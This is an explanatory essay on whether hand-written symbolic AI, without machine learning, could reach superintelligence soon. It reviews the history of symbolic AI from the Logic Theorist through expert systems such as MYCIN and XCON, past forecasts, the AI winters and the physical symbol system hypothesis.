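# Could AI research without machine learning produce superintelligence soon?

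## What the question asks: symbols, learning and superintelligence

Symbolic AI is the branch of AI whose programs use rules, logic and search to work on explicit, human-readable symbols. A symbol might stand for a patient, a fever or a chess piece. A rule links symbols ("if the patient has a fever and a cough, suspect influenza"), and search tries possible steps until a sequence of them reaches a goal. Most AI researchers worked this way from the 1950s to the 1980s, and a minority still do. The philosopher John Haugeland nicknamed the approach "good old-fashioned AI" (GOFAI) in 1985. Today's leading systems, including the large language models behind chatbots, come from machine learning, in which designers fit a system's behaviour to data or experience instead of programming it by hand.

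Two people arguing about whether research that avoids machine learning could produce superintelligence soon might mean different things, because several words in the question are vague.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Those fields cover wisdom and dealing with other people as well as creative work in science. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual could, but they do not qualify because they are not intellects and are worse than one person at many tasks, such as holding a conversation. The definition does not specify how a superintelligence must be built, so a large enough set of hand-written rules would count if it performed well enough. "Soon" means by the mid-2030s, unless a source sets another date.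 The question does not cover emulation, a different route that involves copying a human brain in software.

A superintelligence needs general ability, which is competence across many unrelated tasks, including tasks its designers did not foresee. Many programs beat every human at one task but lack this ability, and critics call them one-trick systems. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which plays at a superhuman level but cannot reuse what it learned in another game, or even in Go on a slightly different board.

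### Symbolic does not mean hand-written

The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), which explain what the EU's AI Act covers, sort machine learning into types by what the system learns from. In supervised learning, the program learns from data with the right answers attached, such as emails that people have marked "spam" or "not spam". In unsupervised learning, it looks for groupings in data without answers. In self-supervised learning, it gets the answers from the data itself, as when a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in existing text. In reinforcement learning, it learns by trial and error, receiving a reward when it does well.

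A neural network is one product of such training and consists of many simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the output to the units after it. Training changes the weights a little at a time to bring the network's output closer to the right answer. The result is a long list of numbers, and no single number can be read as a statement about fever or chess.

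Some symbolic AI, such as inductive logic programming, learns from data instead of being written by hand, so machine learning includes more than neural networks. The EU guidelines nevertheless list inductive logic programming among "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", which they distinguish from machine learning because those approaches draw on knowledge that human experts have encoded.

In the smallest example in Cropper and Dumančić's survey, a program learns a rule for who is happy from facts about four people. Alice and Bob are Lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, Alice and Claire enjoy Lego, and only Alice is happy. The program receives these facts in logical notation and searches possible rules for one that covers Alice and excludes the other three. The rule it finds, which no person wrote, is that anyone who is a Lego builder and enjoys Lego is happy. A neural network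 trained on the same facts would learn numerical weights for the job and the hobby. Both methods generalise from examples and improve with more of them, which is a standard test for machine learning. Cropper and Dumančić remark that calling the first method machine learning surprises many researchers who associate the term only with statistics.

Decision trees are another case. A decision tree is a series of questions in which each answer leads to a further question or to a verdict. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, described a program called ID3 that builds such trees from a table of past cases. His example has 14 Saturday mornings, 9 suitable for some activity and 5 not, with the outlook, temperature, humidity and wind of each. ID3 measures how uncertain the verdict is with the formula

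$$I(p,n) = -\frac{p}{p+n}\log_2\frac{p}{p+n} - \frac{n}{p+n}\log_2\frac{n}{p+n}$$

where $p$ and $n$ are the numbers of suitable and unsuitable mornings. For 9 and 5 this gives 0.940 bits. The program then works out how much uncertainty each possible question would remove. Asking about the outlook removes 0.246 bits, humidity 0.151, wind 0.048 and temperature 0.029, so the outlook goes at the top of the tree. ID3 repeats the calculation for the mornings under each answer. The finished tree passes every overcast morning, asks about humidity when it is sunny and asks about wind when it rains. Anyone can read it, and anyone could have written it, but a program fitted it to data.

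Quinlan had a practical motive for studying how programs could learn rules from cases. Builders of expert systems (programs that apply an expert's if-then rules to cases in one field) got their rules by interviewing specialists. He estimated that interviews usually produced a few rules per working day, while a complex task might need hundreds or thousands. The field calls this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, and learning from cases was one way to avoid it.

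So there are two separate properties, the form that knowledge takes and the way it got into the machine.

| | Written by hand | Learned from data |
|---|---|---|
| **Symbolic** | Expert systems; a chess program that searches through moves and scores positions with its programmers' formula | Decision trees; inductive logic programming |
| **Neural** | Almost empty: a robotic turtle of 1948 with a small pre-wired network | Image classifiers; large language models |

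A person can choose weights by hand when there are only a few. For example, a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, computes the logical "and" if both inputs have a weight of 1 and the unit switches on when the total reaches 2. Nobody knows how to choose billions of weights this way, so the lower left cell contains a curiosity but no significant research programme.

### One diagnosis, by rules and by training

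A toy example shows how the approaches differ in use. The rules and numbers are invented and have no medical standing.

1. IF the temperature is 38 °C or higher, THEN the patient has a fever.
2. IF the patient has a fever AND a cough AND the illness began within a day, THEN the patient has a flu-like illness.
3. IF the patient has a flu-like illness AND influenza is circulating locally, THEN diagnose influenza.

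A patient comes in with a temperature of 39.1 °C and a cough. She was well yesterday, and influenza is going round. The program starts with a list of those four facts and looks for a rule whose conditions they meet. Only rule 1 applies, because rule 2 requires "fever", which is not on the list yet. Rule 1 adds "fever" to the list. Rule 2 then applies and adds "flu-like illness", which lets rule 3 apply, and the program returns "influenza". It can also print the chain of rules it used as an explanation. MYCIN, a well-known medical expert system of the 1970s, had about 450 rules.

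Suppose a second patient is exactly like her, except that he took paracetamol an hour ago and the thermometer reads 37.9 °C. Rule 1 fails, so the other two fail as well, and the program gives no diagnosis. *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence* (Sun, 2026) gives a general account of this weakness. Symbols simplify, and once two different situations have received the same symbol, correct reasoning cannot recover the difference between them. The toy program, for example, treats both 37.9 °C and 36.5 °C as "no fever".

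People who write rules have long known about this problem and have remedies for it. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, describes a 1983 expert system for 17 soybean diseases. Its rule for purple seed stain requires the month to be September or October, so under strict logic a case in late August would fail the whole rule. The system instead scores such a near miss slightly under 1. It averages the scores of a rule's conditions, with crucial symptoms making up 80% of the total and confirming ones 20%. In one worked case, with mildew on the upper side of the leaves, powdery mildew scores 0.9 and downy mildew 0.79, so the system reports powdery mildew and lists downy mildew as an alternative. With mildew on the underside, the scores are 0.64 and 0.9, and the system drops powdery mildew because it ignores anything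 below 0.65. If a fever condition were scored this way, the man with 37.9 °C would get a slightly lower score instead of failing the rule.

A learned classifier starts from records instead of rules. Give a program several hundred past patients, with temperature, cough, speed of onset, local influenza and the confirmed diagnosis for each, and let it train the smallest possible neural network, a single unit. Suppose training settles on

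$$s = 1.5\,(T - 37) + 1.0\,c + 2.0\,o + 1.5\,f - 4.5$$

where $T$ is the temperature and $c$, $o$ and $f$ are 1 if there is a cough, a sudden onset and influenza in the area, and 0 otherwise. The unit turns the score into a probability with $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The woman with 39.1 °C scores 3.15, a 96% probability of influenza. The man with 37.9 °C scores 1.35, or 79%. There is no cliff at 38 °C, and nobody had to decide how much a tenth of a degree should matter.

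The network also fails on a third patient, who has the same readings as the first but flew home last week from a region with malaria, which can look like flu in its early days. It again returns 96% for influenza, because it has no input for travel and the clinic's records contain no malaria. Quinlan warned that historical records may leave out uncommon cases that did not occur while the records were being kept. The three rules get this patient wrong too, but a doctor can add a fourth rule about travel in a minute, while the network needs a new column in the records and enough malaria patients to learn from. However, the doctor has to think of malaria, and then of every other illness that resembles influenza.

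The soybean system also allows a direct comparison between written and learned rules, because it held a set of each for the same diseases. Plant pathologists supplied one set by describing how they diagnose disease, and a program derived the other from a few hundred cases that pathologists had already diagnosed. The experts' rules ranked the correct disease first in 71.8% of 340 cases, and the learned rules did so in 97.6%. The gap is much narrower if a correct answer anywhere on the list of alternatives counts (96.9% against 100%), so the experts' rules fell short mainly in ranking the diseases. The comparison is fair only if the 340 cases were new to the learning program, and it concerns one crop. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986) reported in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15* that another program learned rules as accurate as human experts in three medical domains.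 These results are successes for symbolic AI, but they also depended on machine learning, so they don't support the idea that AI can do without it.

### Three readings of the question

"AI research without machine learning" can mean at least three things.

On the strictest reading, "without machine learning" describes a system in which people wrote all the knowledge and methods and fitted nothing to data, like the toy diagnosis program. Taken completely literally, this would exclude even the soybean pathologists' rules, because the researchers found the 0.65 cut-off by experiment. That seems too strict to be useful, since a designer who adjusts one threshold after watching the results has still written the knowledge by hand.

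On a looser reading, researchers use no machine learning to build the system, but it may learn once it is running, as a hand-built reasoner might store new facts from the books it reads. Its initial competence, including its ability to learn, must come from design rather than training. The European Commission similarly distinguishes between building a system and using it, and treats learning after release as optional.

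The two readings can also differ in the opposite way. If a coding agent (a program that uses a language model to write software) produced a million diagnostic rules, the resulting program might contain nothing learned, even though the research behind it used machine learning at every step.

The third reading includes hybrid, or neurosymbolic, systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic components. For example, a network might analyze an X-ray and pass its findings to a set of written rules. Many people who defend symbols today have something like this in mind. Sun also expects a combination, in which rich learned models do most of the computing and humans use symbols to specify and check what the machines do. Sun argues from general principles, not from an experimental result, but if the argument is right, it counts against hand-written symbols as the main mechanism of a superintelligence.

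The question is about the non-learning system and the research programme that uses no machine learning. Evidence for hybrids does not necessarily support either of them. If the X-ray system works well, the network may be supplying knowledge that nobody managed to write down as rules. Researchers can check this by removing the network and testing how much the rules can do alone.

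## Symbolic AI from 1956 to the 1990s: results and forecasts

For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, most AI programs did not use neural networks. People wrote their rules and search methods by hand, so these programs are the best evidence of what hand-written methods can do alone. Several of the field's founders also gave dates for their predictions, so their forecasts can be compared with what happened.

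### Theorems and general problem solving

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. It proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started with a few axioms and could reuse theorems it had already proved.

It worked backward from the statement it had to prove. Its simplest method was to look for an axiom or earlier theorem that would turn into the goal after a change of variables. Take the goal

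$$(p \rightarrow \neg p) \rightarrow \neg p$$

which means that a statement implying its own negation is false. One axiom is $(A \lor A) \rightarrow A$. Putting $\neg p$ in place of $A$ gives $(\neg p \lor \neg p) \rightarrow \neg p$. *Principia* defines "p implies q" as "not p, or q", so $\neg p \lor \neg p$ is just another way of writing $p \rightarrow \neg p$, and the proof is complete.

If no substitution worked, the program looked for a known theorem of the form $A \rightarrow B$ in which $B$ matched the goal, and made $A$ a subgoal. It then applied the same methods to $A$, repeating this until it reached an axiom or known theorem, or ran out of time or memory. Working backward from the goal kept it from searching through the countless statements that follow from the axioms but are irrelevant to the problem.

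The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems it tried. According to Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children*, one of its proofs was more elegant than Whitehead and Russell's. The program's creators wrote an article about this proof and listed the program as a co-author, but the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* did not publish it.

Their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), was meant to separate the method of solving problems from the subject matter. In *This Could Be Important*, Pamela McCorduck lists the human habits of thought that the two programs captured, including working backward, setting subgoals and "means-ends analysis". In the last of these, the program compares the current state with the goal, picks out a difference and looks for an action that reduces it. If the action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a subgoal. Newell and Simon's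 everyday example was a father who wants to get his son to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce. But the car's battery is dead, so he needs a repair shop, and he needs a telephone to contact the shop.

GPS solved logic exercises and puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. But for each new kind of puzzle, a person first had to describe the possible states, the permitted actions, the differences that mattered and which actions reduced each one. Only the procedure for using this information was general. The National Academy of Sciences' memoir *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how Newell turned to the "limitations and inflexibilities" of these early models and spent decades trying to overcome them. He and Simon nevertheless remained convinced that manipulating symbols was enough for general intelligence, a claim they later named the physical symbol system hypothesis.

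### What the founders predicted

Simon gave the most famous forecasts in AI at a banquet in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, in an address he had written with Newell. Simon and Newell (1958) declared in *Heuristic Problem Solving* that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create". They expected that "in a visible future" machines would handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied".

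They admitted that their evidence was thin. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints long extracts, in which Simon warns that successful programs of this kind "are still very few". He mentions the theorem prover, a computer that designed small electric motors, a fair checkers player, a machine at the University of Illinois that composed music, and a program that had learned to tell the letter A from the letter O. So at least one of the machines behind the forecast relied on machine learning.

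The table sets the main dated forecasts beside the outcomes.

| Forecast | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will be world chess champion | 1967 | IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: a computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | 1967 | No program had done so by 1967 |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: critics will find considerable aesthetic value in a computer's music | 1967 | Computers composed music, but critical acclaim did not follow by 1967 |
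| Simon and Newell, 1957: most theories in psychology will be programs or qualitative statements | 1967 | Computer models influenced psychology, but most theories did not become programs |
| Simon, 1960: machines will be able to do any work a man can do | 1980 | Machines did a few specialised tasks |
| I. J. Good, 1962: machines will set off an explosion in science | 1978 | It did not happen |
| Marvin Minsky, 1967: the problem of creating AI will be "substantially solved" | Within a generation | It remained unsolved in the 1990s |

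Muehlhauser (2016), in *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, went back to the original texts and found that later writers often exaggerate the early hype. For example, when Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", he was discussing which jobs would remain. He expected people to keep an advantage in rough physical environments, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so it is unclear whether he was predicting a machine with human-level intelligence.

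The most extreme quotation may not be authentic. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky, a co-founder of AI research at MIT, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away and would reach genius level within months. Minsky denied saying it. The article also misspelled the name of the robot it was about and described feats the robot could not perform. Minsky's published forecasts were less precise but still optimistic. In 1961, when he was 33, he wrote that machines might surpass humans in general intelligence "within our lifetime", but this had not happened when he died in 2016.

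The mathematician I. J. Good made the forecast closest to superintelligence. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and expected that it would design better machines. In 1962 he guessed that this would happen in 1978, and by 1970 his guess was 1994, give or take ten years. However, he imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby and then educating it, rather than writing its rules by hand.

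Other researchers were more cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, said in 1961 that pattern recognition and translation might require a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function. Neural networks roughly fit this description. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique in 1965 that Muehlhauser judges largely correct. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level machines within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that.

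### SHRDLU and the first cuts

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate at MIT, did more than any other program to revive optimism around 1971. A person typed English sentences about coloured blocks on a simulated table. SHRDLU stacked the blocks as instructed, queried impossible or ambiguous commands, and answered questions about the table's present and past arrangement.

SHRDLU interpreted sentences using a complete list of the objects on the table and their positions. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean that a pyramid already on a block should go into the box, or that the pyramid should go onto a block already in the box. Grammar alone cannot settle this, but the program could check which description matched the table. Winograd had written the grammar, the meanings of the words and the rules for moving blocks, and the program could use each of these to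 help apply the others as it worked through a sentence.

That method depends on a world small enough that every relevant fact about it can be listed. SHRDLU could converse impressively because it had such a list in memory, but nobody has one for even a kitchen.

Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge applied mathematician, made this criticism in the most consequential review of early AI. Britain's Science Research Council, which funded university science, had asked him for an outsider's opinion, and he spent two months reading and talking to researchers. His survey appeared in 1973, with replies from researchers, as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues). He noted that SHRDLU needed a large computer and sophisticated programming to hold even a slow conversation about toy blocks. Extending its methods to a much wider world would run into the combinatorial explosion, the exponential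 growth in the number of possibilities a search must consider.

Lighthill saw respectable progress in practical automation and in computer models of the brain and mind. He was harshest about the work meant to connect the two, chiefly robots and general problem solvers. His main finding was that programs succeeded when their programmers built in a large amount of knowledge about one subject, and disappointed when they aimed for generality. After about 25 years of work, chess programs had reached only the standard of an English county club player, and that was mostly due to the human skill built into their formula for scoring positions.

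Lighthill also reported what some respected scientists had written to him in 1972. They said the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with a human-scale store of knowledge, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill correctly sided with those who thought such general systems were unrealistic in the twentieth century.

He was less reliable on what learning could do. He thought recognising handwritten characters was "completely out of reach" and that learning to recognise speech was feasible only for tiny vocabularies, such as the ten digits. Machine learning had overcome both barriers by the 1990s, when neural networks were reading handwritten digits on cheques and systems that learned statistics from recorded speech were handling large vocabularies.

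Researchers objected at the time. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland replied in the same volume that basic AI research had its own aim, to discover the general principles of intelligent behaviour. John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory, pointed out in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill claimed no previous acquaintance with the field and referred to no specific papers. McCarthy also protested that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning.

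British funders lost confidence anyway, and for almost a decade only a few universities there continued substantial AI research. The cuts had begun earlier in the United States. A government committee concluded in 1966 that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and the government withdrew its support after spending about $20 million. From 1969 a new law required DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to fund projects with a military purpose instead of open-ended research. In 1974 the agency cancelled a $3 million-a-year contract for speech understanding because the system recognised sentences only if the words came in a particular order.

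These years are usually called the first "AI winter", a period in which funding and interest fall, but the historian Thomas Haigh disputes the label. Funding cuts hit a few large laboratories while the field as a whole grew. Membership of the main professional group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in 1978. So symbolic AI's failure to become general in the 1970s did not happen simply because researchers stopped working on it.

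### Expert systems: knowledge instead of generality

Like Lighthill, researchers concluded from the early programs that detailed knowledge of one subject made a program work. They reasoned that they could collect more of this knowledge and stop waiting for a general method. Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford summarized this view as "in the knowledge lies the power".

His example was DENDRAL, which he began in the 1960s with the geneticist Joshua Lederberg. The chemist Carl Djerassi joined later. A mass spectrometer breaks up molecules and records the masses of the fragments, and a chemist uses these to work out the original molecule's structure. DENDRAL generated the structures that were compatible with a chemical formula, used chemists' rules about how molecules break to discard the implausible ones, and ranked the rest by how well they explained the data. It improved as the chemists added rules.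 Lighthill, who harshly criticized general programs, called it an excellent example of successful work.

MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s, applied the same idea to bacterial infections. Its rules linked laboratory results and symptoms to likely organisms, and organisms to antibiotics. MYCIN started from a question, such as which organism was responsible, found the rules that could answer it, and prompted the doctor for the facts those rules required.

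Medical rules are rarely certain, so the doctors who supplied them gave each a "certainty factor" on a scale from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true). One rule held that an organism which is round, takes up a particular stain and grows in chains is probably streptococcus, with a factor of 0.7. If two rules with positive factors $c_1$ and $c_2$ support the same conclusion, MYCIN combines them as

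$$c = c_1 + c_2\,(1 - c_1)$$

A second rule with a factor of 0.4 would raise 0.7 to 0.82. More evidence moves the total closer to 1 but never past it. The method was simple and let experts express doubt, but the numbers were personal estimates instead of measured frequencies. It could also count evidence twice if two rules relied on the same fact.

In a study published in 1979, Victor Yu and colleagues collected treatment recommendations for ten cases of meningitis from MYCIN, from five specialists on the Stanford faculty and from less senior doctors. Eight outside specialists then judged the recommendations without knowing who or what had produced them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's recommendations acceptable, compared with 42.5% to 62.5% for the five faculty members.

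MYCIN's result is a real but small success for hand-written rules in a field where mistakes can kill people. Eight judges rated ten cases, and MYCIN led the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, so the result is better read as a tie with the experts. Hospitals never adopted MYCIN for routine use.

R1, later called XCON, turned expert systems into an industry. It chose and arranged the parts of computers for the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers could order almost any combination of parts, so nearly every machine was different. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where about 90 components should go. DEC had tried several times to automate this with ordinary programs and failed.

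*The Formative Years* (1981) is John McDermott's account of building R1 at Carnegie Mellon University. The first version took three person-months to build and had about 250 rules. A typical rule made the program check for panel space when it was fitting modules into a cabinet, the next module was of a certain kind, and enough suitable slots were free. This version handled simple orders correctly, and McDermott wrongly guessed that it had half the knowledge it needed. He showed its results to DEC's experts and wrote new rules to fix the errors they found. Five months later R1 had about 750 rules, because special cases had required twice as many as the basic task.

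DEC then ran R1 on the company's 50 most recent orders and had six experts check the results. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix and nearly all in details that human configurers did not work out. A typical order took about 1,000 steps, with an average of three options at each. A blind search would therefore have $3^{1000}$ possible paths, a number with 478 digits, but R1 hardly needed to search because its rules determined what to do at every step.

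McDermott acknowledged that his team had been lucky. It had almost started with an older line of DEC computers, which had more than ten times as many components and less precise rules for combining them. He thought that DEC would probably never have adopted R1 if it had. Much of R1's success depended on the choice of a task of the right size, which anyone who saw only the finished system would have missed.

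By 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with an accuracy of 95–98%, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. Middlesex University puts the savings at $25 million a year, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook puts them at $40 million a year, and another common version spreads $40 million over six years. A text from the University of Auckland attributes the figure of $40 million a year to DEC and adds that the system cost "many millions" to build. XCON seems to have saved more than it cost, but how much more is unclear.

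### The bottleneck and brittleness

XCON also shows that a rule base can become hard to maintain when the world it describes keeps changing. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, reported that after seven years XCON had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year. It still worked satisfactorily but was becoming steadily harder to modify, and DEC was rewriting it in a new language designed to make changes easier.

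Changing half of the 6,200 rules each year means changing 3,100. At Quinlan's rate of a few new rules per working day, say three, that would take about five people working full time, although revising a rule may be quicker than extracting a new one from an expert. One company could afford this for one valuable task, but doing it for everything a person knows would be much harder. The knowledge acquisition bottleneck therefore continues after a system is built, because experts have to keep correcting the knowledge they supplied as products, diseases and laws change. Each new rule may also interact with existing ones.

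The other recurring problem was brittleness. A brittle system performs well on the cases its designers had in mind but fails abruptly, often without warning, on cases slightly outside them. McCarthy gave an example in 1984. If a doctor told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of the diarrhoea long before then. MYCIN's rules covered bacteria and drugs but not the need to keep the patient alive during treatment, which a medical student knows without anyone having to write it down.

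The two problems are connected because fixing a brittle system takes more rules, and the bottleneck makes rules hard to add. In 1984 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge, to try to solve both.

### The Fifth Generation and the second winter

Businesses were very enthusiastic about AI despite these worries. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. DEC had 40 expert systems by then, and the chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and 500 in development.

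In 1981 Japan announced its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government plan to build intelligent computers. Its engineers based it on logic programming, in which a programmer writes facts and rules and the computer answers a question by searching for a proof. They designed machines with many processors so that thousands of inferences could run at once. The United States responded with a research consortium, and Britain with the £350 million Alvey programme, which restored some of the funding that British AI research had lost after the Lighthill report.

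Japan's engineers built fast parallel machines for logic, but by the early 1990s the project had ended without reaching its original goals. Faster inference helps a system that already has the right rules and needs time to apply them. XCON and MYCIN were limited mostly by missing rules, which a faster processor could not supply. Ordinary computers were also improving so quickly that specialized hardware soon lost its advantage.

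Cheaper general-purpose workstations also caught up with the computers that American companies built to run Lisp, the favourite programming language of AI researchers. The market for these machines, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed in 1987, at the start of the second AI winter. In 1988 a large Pentagon programme stopped new spending on AI, and in the following years many companies abandoned expert systems that were too costly to maintain.

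Researchers had anticipated the second AI winter. The term "AI winter" comes from a 1984 panel, near the height of the boom, at which Drew McDermott (who did not write R1) warned that inflated expectations could end in disaster. Muehlhauser also found that the enthusiasm of the 1980s was mostly about profitable systems for single tasks. He could find only three individual forecasts of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolated from computing power rather than from expert systems. The second winter was therefore more a commercial disappointment than a failed attempt at general intelligence, which most of the field had already stopped promising.

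### What became ordinary software

Much of symbolic AI is still in use but no longer called AI. The Logic Theorist's programmers had to invent new techniques to write it, and the National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* credits their languages with introducing list processing, recursive programming and stacks, which programmers now take for granted. Lighthill also praised the languages that came out of AI research, including their ability to back up automatically from a dead end and try another route.

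Shakey, the robot in the *Life* article, could barely get down a straight corridor, but A*, the search method its engineers devised to plan its routes, is still a standard tool for finding the shortest path on a map. Companies still use descendants of XCON to check that the parts a customer chooses will fit together. Rule-based software prepared astronomers' observing requests for the Hubble Space Telescope. During the Gulf War of 1990–91, the American military organised transport with an AI planning program that reportedly saved enough money to repay everything DARPA had ever spent on AI. Computer algebra systems and programs that check mathematical proofs also use symbolic methods.

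All of these work in domains where people can state the objects and rules precisely. They show that hand-written knowledge can be valuable and reliable for decades, but none of them became more general as it became more successful.

### What a forecaster can infer

The main lesson is that success in a small domain was a poor guide to general ability. Researchers took the Logic Theorist as a sign that machines would soon handle the whole range of human problems, and some saw SHRDLU as the beginning of general conversation with machines. In each case the program's developers had done part of the thinking in advance, by choosing a manageable domain and deciding what in it mattered, and this work did not carry over to the next domain. A 1982 article in *Fortune*, which Muehlhauser quotes, used the term "first-step fallacy" for the mistake of treating a simple system that works as the first step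 towards an intelligent machine.

A forecaster who sees an impressive new system of hand-written rules should ask how much human work it would take to adapt it to an unrelated task, and whether that amount is falling. For R1, the work increased even within one task, since the special cases took more rules than the basics and the upkeep grew with the rule base.

The forecasts deserve little weight. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. They found that experts' predictions contradicted each other and were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed. The most common prediction was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. This is a reason to distrust any confident forecast, including claims that something cannot happen by the mid-2030s.

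AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares the 1972 survey with modern ones and finds that the 1972 respondents were not much more optimistic than researchers are now. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that the whole field was once deluded and has since become realistic. The respondents were apparently more pessimistic than the few early public forecasts that are often quoted, because famous forecasts come disproportionately from people willing to make bold ones.

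An approach can still succeed after early forecasts about it fail. In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt predicted that his perceptron, an early neural network, might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages. By the 1970s most researchers had given up on such networks, and funding had almost disappeared. Neural networks now do all three, but this took about half a century, better training methods and far more computing power and data.

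## The case that hand-designed symbolic systems can reach general intelligence

Symbolic AI disappointed in the 1970s and 1980s, but that does not prove it must stay narrow. Some researchers have argued ever since that it can become general, and they offer a theory of why symbols are enough for intelligence and several designs for a complete artificial mind.

### The physical symbol system hypothesis

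Newell and Simon gave the standard statement of the theory in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 lecture for the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. They define a physical symbol system as a machine that joins symbols into expressions and has processes that create, change, copy and destroy those expressions. The symbols are physical patterns, such as charges in a memory chip. An expression "designates" an object if the machine can use the expression to affect the object or to behave in a way that depends on the object. For example, a robot might use its symbol for a block to pick the block up. The machine "interprets" an expression if the expression stands for a process and the machine can carry out that process, as a computer does when it runs a stored program.

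Their argument has five steps:

1. Physical symbol systems exist. A general-purpose computer running a symbol-handling language such as Lisp is very close to being one.
2. Programs of this kind already act intelligently on many tasks, from puzzles and scheduling to interpreting visual scenes, and the range keeps widening.
3. Models of this kind also explain much of how people solve problems, form concepts and remember.
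4. No rival theory shows how intelligent behaviour in complex tasks could arise. The older schools of psychology are too vague to turn into a working program.
5. Therefore a physical symbol system "has the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

The conclusion contains two claims. The sufficiency claim is that a large enough symbol system can be organised to show general intelligence, and steps 1 and 2 support it. The necessity claim is that anything with general intelligence, including a person, will turn out on analysis to be a symbol system. This claim depends on steps 3 and 4. Newell and Simon called the conclusion an empirical generalisation, not a theorem, and accepted that it could be false.

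The claim that symbols are necessary for general intelligence has become harder to defend. Step 4 no longer holds, because neural networks are a specific, working rival. David Touretzky and Dean Pomerleau pointed out in 1994 that if any digital signal counts as a symbol, the hypothesis only means that a computer can be intelligent, which hardly anyone in AI disputes. So a defender gains little by replying that neural networks are symbol systems too because they run on digital computers. But the case for hand-designed systems doesn't depend on necessity. If symbols are sufficient, people could build a general intelligence from them even if neural networks offer another way.

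Sufficiency is more plausible, but it is only a claim that a suitable program exists, however hard that program is to find. The lecture illustrates the difference with chess. It is easy to test whether a position is checkmate, and easy to write a program that generates legal moves, but nobody knows how to write one that generates only winning moves. Similarly, we can generate programs and could recognise a generally intelligent one, but we don't know how to generate only intelligent ones. Even at a length of 1,000 bits, enough for about two lines of text, there are $2^{1000}$ possible programs, a number with 302 digits. Programmers don't search blindly, but the hypothesis would be equally true whether they needed ten years to find a suitable program or ten thousand.

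Newell and Simon thought that the main limits on progress were modest funding and the "substantial system-building effort" that each major new task required. They treated this effort as a practical matter, but if it doesn't shrink from one task to the next, it is the central problem. They also set the target at the human range of behaviour, so the claim that such systems could reach superintelligence would need a further argument.

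### McCarthy's programme: telling a machine facts

In *Programs with Common Sense*, which he presented in 1958, John McCarthy proposed reducing the effort with an "advice taker", a program that people could improve by telling it things instead of rewriting it. He said that a program has common sense if it automatically works out a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it is told and what it already knows.

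His example was a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. The program starts with facts in logical notation:

$$at(I, desk),\quad at(desk, home),\quad at(car, home),\quad at(home, county),\quad at(airport, county)$$

The program also has general rules: if one thing is at a second and the second is at a third, then the first is at the third; and a person can walk between places at home and drive between places in the county. From these the program can deduce that the man should walk to his car and drive to the airport. If someone later adds that a bus runs from the house to the airport, the same reasoning process can use that fact without any change to the program. The best form of the claim that symbolic systems are easy to correct is that a person can add a fact once, in a readable form, and the system can apply it wherever it is relevant.

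The trouble is that people leave a great deal unsaid when they tell each other facts. In 1969, McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described one instance, which they called the frame problem. A logical description of an action has to include what the action doesn't change. Walking to the car doesn't move the airport or change the car's colour, but a program can't deduce either without a statement to that effect. With $n$ actions and $m$ properties, someone may have to write up to $mn$ such statements, or 100,000 for 100 actions and 1,000 properties.

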